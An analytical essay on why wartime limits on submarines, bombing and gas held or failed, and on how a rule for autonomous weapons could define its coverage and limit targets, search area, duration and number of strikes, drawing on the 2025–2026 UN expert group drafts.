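At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, governments banned dropping explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. They gave up little by agreeing, because nobody could yet steer a balloon to a target. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were coming into use. Britain and the United States renewed it, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not, and all the main powers bombed from the air in the First World War.

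A commission of lawyers from six countries tried again at The Hague in 1922 and 1923. Their draft forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and listed the permitted targets, such as troops, arms factories and military transport lines. Crews could not attack even these targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. In a zone of ground fighting, however, they could bomb a town if they had reason to think the military forces there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the draft as a treaty.

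Interest in limiting air warfare remained strong, though. Legro found that British officials in 1938 considered giving up the naval blockade, their most effective weapon at sea, in exchange for restrictions on air warfare. When war began, Britain and Germany agreed not to bomb undefended civilians and cities.

The agreement was unclear from the first month. German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940, and historians still dispute whether these were legitimate attacks on defended cities. On the night of 11 May 1940 British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, possibly without the cabinet's approval, and four days later the government approved an air offensive against Germany. Germany did not retaliate against Britain, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked under the pressure of the fighting in France.

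The only limit left was that neither side bombed the other's capital. On 24 August 1940 twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and bombed the city, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden such raids and sent the crews to the infantry. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Legro presents evidence that Churchill knew the London raid was a mistake. In July he had already asked for plans to bomb Berlin from 1 September. Germany began mass raids on London in September, and by May 1941 its bombers had killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain.

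By then the British could not have followed the rule even if they had wanted to, at least at night. In August 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of photographs taken during raids, found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Daylight raids were more accurate, but the British had lost too many aircraft in them. In July the Air Ministry had already made the morale of German civilians one of its bombers' main targets.

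### The promise not to use gas first

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Alfred Mahan, an American naval officer at the conference, objected that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had adopted them anyway (quoted in Watts). In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could argue that it had kept to the text. Both sides used gas for the rest of the war.

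The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed this loophole by banning the use in war of poisonous gases, similar materials and bacteriological weapons. It did not ban stockpiles, and many states joined with what Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, calls "hefty reservations". Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, considered themselves bound only towards other parties, and no longer bound towards any enemy that used gas first or had an ally that did. In effect, the ban became a promise not to use gas first, enforced by the threat of retaliation from stockpiles. These became very large during the Second World War, when the United States made more than 100,000 tons of chemical agents and Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a new nerve agent.

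Either side could have treated several incidents in Europe as the start of gas warfare. Polish troops used mustard gas at the Jasło bridge in September 1939 and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it for propaganda. In summer 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns, but their superiors decided that the evidence was insufficient. In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. The gas killed sailors and drifted over the town, and the Allies censored the news. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell blew up an Allied depot and sent gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who accepted the explanation, that it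 was an accident. These episodes, which Legro draws from military archives and memoirs, show both commands working to maintain the limit on gas.

The ban failed outside Europe. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol when Italy invaded in October 1935, and from December Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and villagers who had no protection. Italy called this a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions in July 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. By 1942 the British had reports that left little doubt about this, but the army preferred to ignore them because a British response might have led Japan to use gas in India.

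### Four explanations for the difference

Gas may have lasted as a forbidden weapon because armies thought they could do without it. Chemical shells clogged supply lines and slowed the fast advances that German doctrine relied on, and soldiers with masks could survive an attack. Trabucco adds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. This fits the submarine by 1942 but fits 1939 less well, when Germany had about 26 ocean-going U-boats, a third of which could normally be on station, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. Attacking without warning promised little, yet Germany dropped the rule against it within weeks. Bombing also achieved little in 1940 and 1941. British officers, meanwhile, concluded from gas tests in December 1939 that they had "a potential weapon of great value". Military value helps to explain these cases only if it means the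 value commanders believed a weapon had.

Fear of retaliation better explains the use of gas, because it accounts for who the victims were. Italy gassed Ethiopians, who had no gas, but not the British in North Africa. Japan used gas widely against China but hardly at all against the Americans. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, agrees that fear of an Allied response strongly influenced at least the German armed forces, alongside shortages of raw materials and of the latest agents in a usable form. Fear of retaliation also helps explain submarine warfare, since the British surface fleet soon drove much of Germany's merchant shipping off the seas and left Britain few ships to sink in return. It does not explain bombing, because each side could hit the other's cities, yet after the mistaken raid on London each reprisal provoked a larger one. Nor does it easily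 explain why the Allies still withheld gas in 1945, when Germany and Japan had little left to answer with. American troops burned Japanese soldiers out of caves with flamethrowers, while some considered gas illegitimate for the same task.

Legro's own explanation is military culture, a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. These shape which weapons the service trains with and how it interprets accidents. Dönitz taught U-boat crews to be aggressive and to attack trade, so sinking the *Athenia* was a mistake they were likely to make. The British navy revered the battleship and trained its submarines to hunt warships. Its first mistake, on 10 September 1939, was to torpedo one of its own submarines, HMS *Oxley*. That December the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away and surfaced to order it to stop, as the law required, but an aircraft forced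 the submarine to dive. The British air force was built around bombing the enemy's homeland and treated the London raid as grounds for escalation. The German air force, which existed mainly to support the army, had ignored the British raids in May. Both armies disliked gas and explained away each incident involving it.

Legro tests the theory against seven episodes and finds that it predicts all of them, while the usual assumption that armed forces always push for escalation predicts only three. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Legro both described the cultures and judged the results, knowing how each episode had ended. The theory also fails on the American submarine order. Legro describes the US Navy as having neglected submarines between the wars, and its captains had trained to respect merchant ships, yet it abandoned the rule within hours. Britain's navy, which was centred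 on battleships, dropped the rule too. Culture also cannot explain why the same Italian army used gas in Ethiopia but not against the British. Legro could answer that the article deals with accidents and not deliberate decisions, but a rule has to survive both.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) looks instead at the rule's wording. Enemies in wartime can rarely negotiate, so each has to guess which limit the other will recognise. "No gas" needs no explanation, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling thinks other limits, such as allowing only defenders to use gas, might have made sense and even been fairer, but neither side could have counted on the other to choose the same one. In *Arms and Influence*, he adds that the Geneva Protocol does not by itself explain why nobody used gas in Europe, but that it gave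 both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, under threat of reciprocal use.

The European record fits the idea that simple limits hold better than qualified ones, since the rules on submarines and bombing both permitted some attacks. In the air war, the simple limit on bombing capitals lasted three months longer than the vaguer one. But "no gas" was just as simple in Ethiopia and China, where it failed. The submarine rule was also clear. According to a statement of October 1939 in ibiblio's *Legal Rights in the War at Sea* (1939), nobody disagreed about the duty to make crews safe, and the Nuremberg judges called the Protocol explicit. German and American commanders understood the rule but found that obeying it put them at too great a military disadvantage. A simple rule seems to help enemies settle on the same limit if they already want one, but does little to make them want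 it.

### The three rules under the five tests

The five questions for judging a past rule separate the cases fairly well. The gas column has to cover two different records.

| Test | Submarines | Bombing | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it bind the states with the weapon? | Yes, including Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States | Only through pledges made at the start of the war | Yes in Europe and for Italy; not Japan or the United States |
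| Did it cost them something? | Yes, surprise, and often the whole attack | Yes for Britain, less for Germany | Some in Europe; more against troops without masks |
| Could others see a breach and its author? | Usually, though Germany blamed mines | They saw the bombs but could not tell accident from policy | Yes, from the wounds, though governments often chose to doubt them |
| Did anyone answer a breach? | Britain armed its ships and later dropped the rule; Nuremberg imposed no penalty | Reprisals, which ended the limit | Credible threats in Europe; weak sanctions for Ethiopia; almost nothing for China |
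| Did it survive the war? | No | No | Yes in Europe, no in China |

The submarine rule had the strongest legal commitment of the three, yet it failed first. Some states had not joined the gas ban, and it held only where the potential victims could retaliate with gas. Without that threat, a prohibition gave little protection to Ethiopia, and later to civilians in Syria.

If a rule has an exception for honest mistakes, a log that only the attacker keeps is poor evidence of compliance. In September 1939 a German naval staff officer suggested letting U-boats sink darkened ships, provided that captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. Dönitz testified that the navy never issued such an order, although the captain of U-30 had given the same excuse.

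### Which autonomous weapons resemble the submarine

A rule on an autonomous weapon resembles the London Protocol if obeying it removes the reason for having the weapon. Requiring a sailor to approve each shot would do this to the Phalanx gun, which has only seconds to stop a missile. It would do the same to a self-launching mine moored in deep water, where nobody can reach it by radio. The radar-hunting Harpy would lose much of its usefulness, but not all. Its Israeli successor, the Harop, has a camera and a link to an operator, so a version that could obey the rule already exists. However, that version depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

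Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance show most clearly how the submarine's history could be repeated. A rule that a pilot must steer until impact would remove the guidance's advantage against jamming. A rule that the pilot must choose the target would preserve most of that advantage for now. But jamming weakens this second rule in the same way that arming merchant ships weakened the London Protocol. Jamming is an ordinary act of self-defence, and as it improves, human control becomes a greater disadvantage for the attacker. If jammers cut the link before a pilot can see any target, the second rule becomes as hard to keep as the first.

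The closest parallel to the place-of-safety rule would be a duty to spare soldiers who surrender, applied to a drone whose software picks out people. Such a drone cannot take prisoners, just as a U-boat could not take passengers. Under the Nuremberg judges' reasoning, that would be a reason not to attack, but navies on both sides of the war had rejected this conclusion for submarines.

The comparison fails because the targets differ. The Protocol protected merchant ships, which were the submarines' main targets, so the rule conflicted with the weapon's purpose in every attack on them. Radars, warships and incoming missiles have no such protection. A limit that keeps a radar-hunting munition away from towns, or stops an automatic gun from firing over them, hinders its user only when the enemy is there. Such limits are therefore much easier to keep than the submarine rule, at least until the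 fighting reaches a city.

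## Deciding which weapons the rule covers

Drafters first have to decide which weapons the rule covers, because a limit on where a radar-hunting munition may search has no effect if its owner can argue that the munition falls outside the rule. They can define coverage by class of weapon, by what a system is capable of, or by how someone is operating it at the time. The Patriot missile battery, for example, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. A rule based on class would cover it if air-defence missiles were on the list. A rule based on capability would cover every battery all the time, because each has an automatic mode. A rule based on operation would cover a battery only while its crew had that mode switched on.

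### Class, capability and mode of operation

A list of weapon classes is the easiest boundary to apply, because an officer can check it against an inventory and an enemy against wreckage. But autonomy is not a class of weapon as mines are. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writing on the ICRC's blog, reports that Pakistan and Palestine regard it as a capability that armed forces can add to existing weapons, and so see no need to agree on a definition before agreeing on rules. India disagrees, arguing that without a definition states cannot know what they are regulating.

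Bruun sides with Pakistan and Palestine, arguing that a two-tier rule needs no agreed class of weapons. Most governments now favour such a rule, which would ban some autonomous weapons or uses and restrict the rest. Earlier treaties based prohibitions on functions, effects and uses as well as on a weapon's physical description, but those that prohibit a use still define the object concerned. The protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, restricts attacks near civilians but first defines an incendiary weapon, and that definition turned out to be its weak point. India is right at least that the terms that determine when a rule applies have to be settled.

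If the rule defines weapons by capability, it covers a weapon whose automatic mode nobody has switched on yet. Tsagas notes that a definition based on function does not depend on any particular technology, but may cover too much, since equipment that is not attached to a weapon can also help to select targets. In Geneva, some delegations wanted a narrow definition so that new rules would not cover weapons they already used lawfully.

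A rule that applies only while a weapon is operated autonomously matches the danger most closely and places the fewest duties on owners, since a Patriot crew that approves each launch would have no new ones. But outsiders cannot see which mode a crew has chosen. The rule also takes effect too late to require testing or legal review, which have to happen before anyone uses the weapon.

### How earlier rules drew the line

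Protocol I of the Conventional Weapons Convention bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Protocol IV bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It does not ban range-finding and targeting lasers. Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), credits both protocols with drawing narrow lines that engineers could understand and test. The bans' success is only partly due to their clear wording. Bruun observes that the Convention's outright bans mostly concern weapons that armed forces had shown no interest in, so few people had a reason to look for gaps.

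Protocol III covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and it exempts those whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as smoke and illumination rounds. White phosphorus ignites in air, produces thick smoke and can burn flesh to the bone. A government can call a shell filled with it a smoke shell, and the protocol then doesn't cover it.

American artillery in Fallujah, Iraq, fired white phosphorus in November 2004 to drive insurgents out of trenches so that explosive shells could kill them, as the Pentagon acknowledged a year later. Human Rights Watch documented Israeli white phosphorus shells bursting over crowded parts of Gaza in the war of 2008–09, and verified further Israeli use in Gaza and Lebanon in October 2023. The United States joined Protocol III only in 2009 and Israel never has, so the Protocol bound neither state in these cases. Even if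 it had, both could have argued that it did not cover the shells. The Protocol's wording has not changed since 1980. Closing the gap would take consensus among the parties, and in 2021 Russia helped to block a proposal just to hold talks on the subject.

If a rule covered only systems "primarily designed" to attack without an operator, a manufacturer could avoid it by selling the same drone as a piloted aircraft with an autonomous backup. Wording like Protocol IV's, which applies even if the prohibited function is only one of several, would close that gap.

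A numerical limit can cause as much argument as an adverb, even though it looks more exact. The 1987 INF treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For ballistic missiles, range meant the longest distance at which the owner had tested the missile, which worked because no army would trust one far beyond its tested range. Engineers can trust a cruise missile after testing it at half its range, so for cruise missiles the treaty used the distance a missile could fly in its "standard design mode" until its fuel ran out. Only the owner had the design data needed to settle a dispute about that distance. A former American negotiator, writing for Just Security about a 2014 accusation that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile, recalls that the delegation knew the treaty's wording might cause trouble.

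The negotiator suggests two remedies for autonomous weapons. A threshold of zero would cover a whole class of weapons whatever their range, but might ban some that states insist on keeping. A detailed exchange of information would keep the threshold workable, but armed forces may refuse to share the details. The same difficulty would arise if a rule covered only munitions able to search for more than, say, 30 minutes, because a manufacturer could test the software for ten minutes and be confident that it would work for two hours.

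### The definition in the 2026 expert text

Paragraph 25 of the expert text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life and without a human operator intervening. Delegations argued over nearly every part of this description.

The central words are "is capable of". Before the group adopted the text, its Chair stated for the record that these words govern everything after them, and that a system's design purpose and primary function don't matter. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had considered proposals based on design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Ireland had warned that "designed to" would open a loophole. The experts thus avoided the mistake in Protocol III and, in effect, set no minimum level of capability.

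In the EJIL: Talk! article discussed earlier, Aurel Sari worries that, for networked weapons, the word "capable" could literally cover a single sensor or computer merely because it could contribute to an attack. Sari thinks the phrase "operating together" makes this worse. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which meant that each had to be necessary for the weapon to work. Those drafts did not cover a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, nobody can list in advance which parts of a network make up the weapon.

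The Chair said that the new phrase had the same meaning as the old one. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Germany likewise called it a simpler way to express functional integration, but South Africa welcomed it because it accommodated functions carried out as part of a broader set of systems. Sari's doubt seems justified, because delegations accepted the same words for different reasons. A national rule could avoid the problem by covering only components the weapon needs to find or attack its target.

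The verbs "identifying, selecting, and engaging" leave another gap. The "and" means that the rule covers only systems able to do all three. An agreed conclusion of 2019 used "or", and a draft of November 2024 used "and/or" between the first two. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, discusses the June draft and sees an advantage in "and", because it excludes software that only gives advice and missiles that only carry out a human's choice. But if selection means final approval, a system could fall outside the definition because a person approves its targets, even if that person approves whatever it proposes. Sari would drop "identify", read "select" as including it, and ask which parts of selection people performed and which they delegated. That is a better question, but a definition cannot specify how careful a human approval has to be. The stress on capability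 helps a little, because a system that waits for approval may still be able to fire without it.

The definition's link to loss of life was a compromise. Israel, Greece and South Korea wanted lethality in the main sentence, while Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant not to kill. Under paragraph 25b, a use that kills nobody does not take a system out of the definition. The test is also whether the way a system engages its target could kill, so a munition aimed at radar equipment counts if it could kill the radar's crew. A weapon that cannot kill anyone seems to fall outside the definition. In its statement *Box I* (2025), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, describes lethality as an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic. A rule on use has little reason to require lethality, since the law of war protects homes and power stations as well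 as lives.

Paragraph 25a excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets beforehand. Programming the system with a set of potential targets, or their characteristics, is not enough to exclude it. Norway gave the example of one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, or a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a group. Similarly, the Chair's recorded understanding is that a particular formation is a specific group, but a category within which the system itself picks objects is not.

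The exclusion depends on what people did in a given attack, so paragraph 25 considers both what a weapon can do and how people operate it. Ireland argued, in the United Nations transcript of 31 August, that an operator's assessment of a chosen target becomes less reliable the longer and farther the system operates. Brazil wanted the exclusion to require that people also determine the moment and circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that the exclusion should depend on who determines the target, and Singapore replied that people can only anticipate circumstances, not determine them. Ireland has the stronger argument for weapons that fly for hours, because the convoy on a road at noon may have been replaced by ambulances two hours later. A drafter can meet Singapore's point by making the exclusion expire after a fixed time or when the target leaves a stated area.

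### Five hard cases

Each boundary gives different results for the weapons that armed forces already own.

| Case | By class | By capability | By operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence gun in automatic mode | Navies would keep it off the list | Covered in every mode | Covered while the automatic mode is on |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Easy to list | Covered | Covered when it searches an area |
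| Piloted drone with automatic terminal guidance | Hard to tell from other drones | Covered if its software can choose a target | Not covered while the pilot chooses |
| Sea mine | Already a class of its own | Disputed | Covered once armed |
| Target-proposing software | Not a weapon | Covered only as part of a weapon system | Covered if its output fires a weapon |

The ship's gun, Phalanx, looks like the easiest case, but Britain argued in 2018 that it can detect targets from parameters its controller sets but cannot select them by its own reasoning. If selecting requires reasoning, the radar-hunting Harpy would fall outside the rule too. Paragraph 25a makes that argument difficult, because a system is not excluded just because people set characteristics in advance. The safeguards PAX sees in such defences are better reasons for placing light duties on the gun's use than for leaving it outside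 the rule.

Whether an operation boundary covers the radar-hunting munition depends on how it is launched. Sari explains that an anti-radar missile only refines its aim when a pilot fires it at one known radar. If the pilot lets the seeker home in on any radar in an area, the same kind of missile selects its own target. A rule that exempted launches at a known radar would also need a provision for cases where that radar switches off and the seeker finds another.

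Whether the rule covers the piloted drone depends on what its software could do without the pilot. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), distinguishes software that can only draw an operator's attention to objects from software that can also act on them. If a drone can steer itself into those objects, and only a setting makes it wait for the pilot's click, it is arguably already "capable" under paragraph 25, although each attack on a vehicle the pilot picked would fall under the exclusion.

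Delegations largely set mines aside, and the United States argued that the Convention's amended protocol on mines already deals with them. But that protocol covers mines on land and expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines concerns those that explode on contact. Sari excludes mines because they merely react and compare nothing. This is true of a contact mine but not of the American CAPTOR, which recognised submarines by their sound. China warned that a test based on the moment of engagement would cover passively triggered weapons that have existed since the First World War. A drafter could avoid this by covering sea mines that distinguish between targets and leaving the simplest mines to the older rules.

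SIPRI judged that an earlier draft of the definition would not cover software that proposes targets. The words "operating together" make that exclusion less certain where the software sends its output directly to a weapon.

No single boundary handles all five well. A boundary based on capability works best for duties that owners can carry out before a war, such as testing, legal review and training, while one based on operation works best for limits on particular attacks. If a rule used both, the gun would need a review whatever mode its crew preferred, but the limits on where it may fire by itself would apply only in automatic mode. The ICRC (2026) similarly combines two boundaries in its proposed ban on targeting people, which covers autonomous weapons "designed or used" for that purpose. A government whose forces used such a weapon against people could not escape the ban by describing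 its design differently.

### When an update moves a weapon across the line

Suppose an army owns 10,000 drones that can follow a target only after a pilot has marked it. Overnight it installs software that lets them mark a target themselves if the radio link fails, without changing the airframe, camera or warhead. Under a list of classes, the drones' status would stay the same. Under a boundary based on operation, it would change only when a unit first used the new function. Under a capability boundary, all 10,000 drones would become autonomous weapons by morning, possibly before any lawyer had reviewed them or any commander had learned what they could now do.

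A software update can change what a drone is capable of, so the rule must define "capable". Drafters of the rules on blinding lasers and undetectable fragments hardly faced this problem, because changing those weapons meant rebuilding them. If "capable" refers only to the software installed today, an army can keep a tested update on a server and install it when war begins. If it refers to anything the hardware could do with new software, the rule would cover almost every guided weapon with a camera and a processor, and few governments would accept that. A workable middle course is to count functions that are installed but locked, as well as functions that the owner has already tested on that type of weapon and could install.

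The rule also needs to say which changes to a weapon require a review. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, would have had states review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. That is sensible for new functions, but "significant" leaves as much room for argument as "primarily". A patch that helps software recognise tanks under camouflage netting may also make it mistake covered farm machinery for tanks, and its developer may honestly think the change minor. Requiring a check after any change to the targeting software would be safer, with a short repeat of earlier tests for small patches and a full legal review where the weapon gains a function. The same draft would have barred systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention,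 including through machine learning during a mission. Without such a bar, a weapon could become one the rule covers without any software update.

An army may also claim that the rule no longer covers a weapon because it has deleted a function, which it could reinstall just as quickly. Whether outsiders could detect either change is a separate problem, but the rule can at least make clear to the owner whether the weapon is covered. It can tie a weapon's status to a named software version, keep the weapon covered until the owner has removed the function from every copy and destroyed the means of restoring it, and forbid a commander to launch a version that reviewers have not cleared.

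## Limiting targets, area, time and number of attacks

Before launching a radar-hunting munition, a commander decides what it looks for, where and for how long it searches, and how many times it may strike, and assesses which civilians are likely to be nearby. Rules on use can limit each of these factors. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, calls for legal duties to control the time, duration and location of every use, so that users can apply the wider law of war.

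### How each limit reduces harm

Suppose a loitering munition searches 100 square kilometres of coast for air-defence radars. The area holds two enemy radars and 40 civilian emitters that resemble them, such as harbour and weather radars. The seeker has a 0.9 chance of matching each enemy radar to its target profile and a 0.01 chance of matching each civilian emitter. The figures are invented, but real ones would go through the same arithmetic. Over a full search, the expected numbers are:

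- right matches: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- wrong matches: 40 × 0.01 = 0.4

Of the 2.2 expected matches, 0.4 are wrong, or 18%. The seeker mistakes only one civilian emitter in a hundred for a radar, but the share of wrong matches is high because civilian emitters outnumber radars twenty to one.

If the commander cuts the search to 25 square kilometres that hold both radars and only ten of the civilian emitters, the munition should still make 1.8 right matches but only 0.1 wrong ones, so about 5% are wrong. This improvement depends on knowing where the radars are. If the commander picked a quarter of the coast at random, the expected numbers of right and wrong matches would both fall to a quarter, and the share of wrong ones would stay at 18%. The smaller area would still expose fewer civilian objects to each launch, but much of the benefit of an area limit comes from the reconnaissance needed to make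 a small area useful.

Duration matters because radars move. Their crews know that such munitions exist, so they transmit briefly, switch off and drive away. If each radar has a 50% chance of having left the smaller area, the expected number of correct matches falls to 0.9 and the share of wrong matches doubles. If both radars have left, every match is wrong, however good the seeker is.

| Search | Right matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
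|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sq km, both radars present | 1.8 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 25 sq km, both radars known to be inside | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 25 sq km, chosen at random | 0.45 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 25 sq km, each radar has an even chance of having left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 25 sq km, both radars gone | 0 | 0.1 | 100% |

Limiting the type of target makes the seeker less likely to match the wrong object. If the profile covers only one model of radar, whose signal no civilian equipment shares, the chance of a wrong match might fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Expected wrong matches over the full 100 square kilometres would then drop to 0.04, about 2% of all expected matches. But the munition would ignore every other model of enemy radar.

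These calculations rely on error rates from tests, but the seeker may meet equipment that the testers never recorded. Suppose ten of the 40 civilian emitters are a new harbour radar that the seeker mistakes for a military one half the time. On average, it would wrongly match five of them. One munition with one warhead can hit only one, but a dozen munitions with the same software share the same fault and could hit all five. With a cap of two strikes, after which a person has to review the results, they could hit at most two before the review. The cap also guards against surplus munitions, because once the two enemy radars are destroyed, any munition still in the air can find only civilian emitters.

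Counting a weapon's right and wrong matches does not measure the harm to people nearby, since a right match on a radar beside a block of flats may kill dozens and a wrong one on an unmanned weather station may hurt nobody. A limit on civilian presence keeps the search area away from towns or delays the launch until people have left. It relies on information that goes out of date quickly, so it also needs a short search time. The limit gives the enemy a reason to park radars next to houses. The proportionality rule already does that, and the law of war forbids using civilians as a shield, so the limit probably adds only a little to the temptation.

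### What the 2025 and 2026 drafts required

The December 2025 draft included most of these limits as measures that states "should" take. It called on states to ensure that the people responsible could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. A separate measure would have kept the weapons within "a defined perimeter" and restricted their use to "military objects" to reduce harm to civilians. The draft did not restrict the weapons to places without civilians or ban attacks on people. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope.

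The Chair issued a new version of the rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report on 7 July (UNODA, 2026). The ICRC found that the July draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature and still did not ban targeting people, but it urged governments to keep the draft as a baseline. Human Rights Watch asked governments to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and thought that anything less would undo years of progress.

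By the final week of talks, the text under discussion no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC supported them because a number gives practical meaning to the vaguer "scale" of an operation. It also pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time.

The measure on limits had also become weaker because, as the ICRC told the meeting, it now required only that a user *can* do the things listed. A munition with an adjustable timer would satisfy that wording even if every commander set the timer to its maximum. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Canada, by contrast, argued that the right measures depend on the context and are not cumulative obligations. The ICRC thought that every measure was necessary for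 every autonomous weapon and that only the details would vary.

On 3 September the Chair circulated a revision that removed a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Cuba, Chile and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the removal, according to the United Nations record of that afternoon. This cut matters less for a rule on use than the loss of the targeting limits, because the paragraph concerned possession.

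The Chair described the revised paragraph on measures as essentially the language of the 2023 report, with some clarification, so the group's wording on these limits is roughly what it was three years earlier. In describing the changes, the Chair did not mention restoring the rule that limits targets to military objectives by nature or adding a ban on targeting people, and nothing in the public record suggests that either was added during the closed talks before adoption. Austria later complained at the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

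### The case for and against "by nature"

Under Additional Protocol I, forces may attack an object if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a mountain pass may qualify by its location. A hotel may qualify by its purpose if the enemy is about to turn it into a headquarters, and a school may qualify by its use if it has a machine gun on its roof. The hotel and the school can stop being lawful targets without any change that a sensor would detect.

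The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. People would still make the harder judgement of whether a civilian-looking object is serving the enemy. Some risk of an unlawful strike would remain, because a tank may be in a museum or a warship may have surrendered, but commanders can check for those cases more easily than they can check every lorry in a district.

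This limit needs more careful wording than the December draft gave it. That draft, which the ICRC cites as an earlier version of its proposal, used the phrase "military objects", which the treaties do not define. A government could read the phrase as covering anything that counts as a military objective, including a school with a gun placed in it, and the measure would then repeat existing law.

Much of the opposition is to adding anything to existing law. Laura Varella of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, describes the disagreement in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026). At the March session some delegations opposed certain concepts, above all human control, because existing law does not contain them. Pakistan answered that the test should be whether a safeguard can deal with present-day problems. The ICRC wanted the text to add specific measures as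 well as restate the law. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm to civilians, but offered no evidence there. India, whose concern was narrower, wanted measures that armed forces could carry out in operations.

A stronger, military objection is that the limit would forbid some lawful attacks that some forces would want to make. Armed groups own few tanks and no warships, and they fight from pickup trucks. Russian assault troops in Ukraine have ridden motorcycles and ordinary cars. Autonomous drones that could attack only armoured vehicles would be much less useful against such enemies, especially when jamming prevented pilots from controlling drones remotely.

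However, the limit restricts less than this suggests, because the expert text exempts attacks on specific targets. A pilot could still pick out one motorcycle and let the drone finish the attack. The limit would only stop software from choosing among motorcycles. It would have almost no effect on the owners of ship-defence guns and radar-hunting munitions, since those weapons already attack objects that are military by nature. Resistance is therefore likely to come from armies that expect to fight at close range against an enemy that uses jamming, and a drafter might win over the rest by starting with weapons used at sea and in air defence.

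### The dispute over targeting people

The ICRC proposed a separate paragraph banning the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the mine treaties.

The ICRC argues for the ban because it finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also argues that they could breach the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It warns that the weapons might spread to police forces, which human rights law allows to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and that states or armed groups might acquire or modify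 them for deliberate abuses, including terrorism.

The arithmetic of the radar example supports the concern about civilians. In a village with 20 enemy soldiers and 2,000 civilians, a weapon with the same match probabilities as before, 0.9 for each soldier and 0.01 for each civilian, should make 18 right matches and 20 wrong ones. An error rate of one in a hundred is also optimistic when a fighter may differ from a farmer only in what he is doing.

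Governments that want to keep this option can answer that soldiers are lawful targets almost all the time, and that the village is a bad place to use the weapon. An evacuated strip between two trench lines may contain no civilians, in which case the same calculation gives no wrong matches. They can add that a strike on a tank kills its crew, so a rule that allows the strike but protects the infantry walking beside the tank looks arbitrary. A country short of soldiers may also badly need machines to guard its front.

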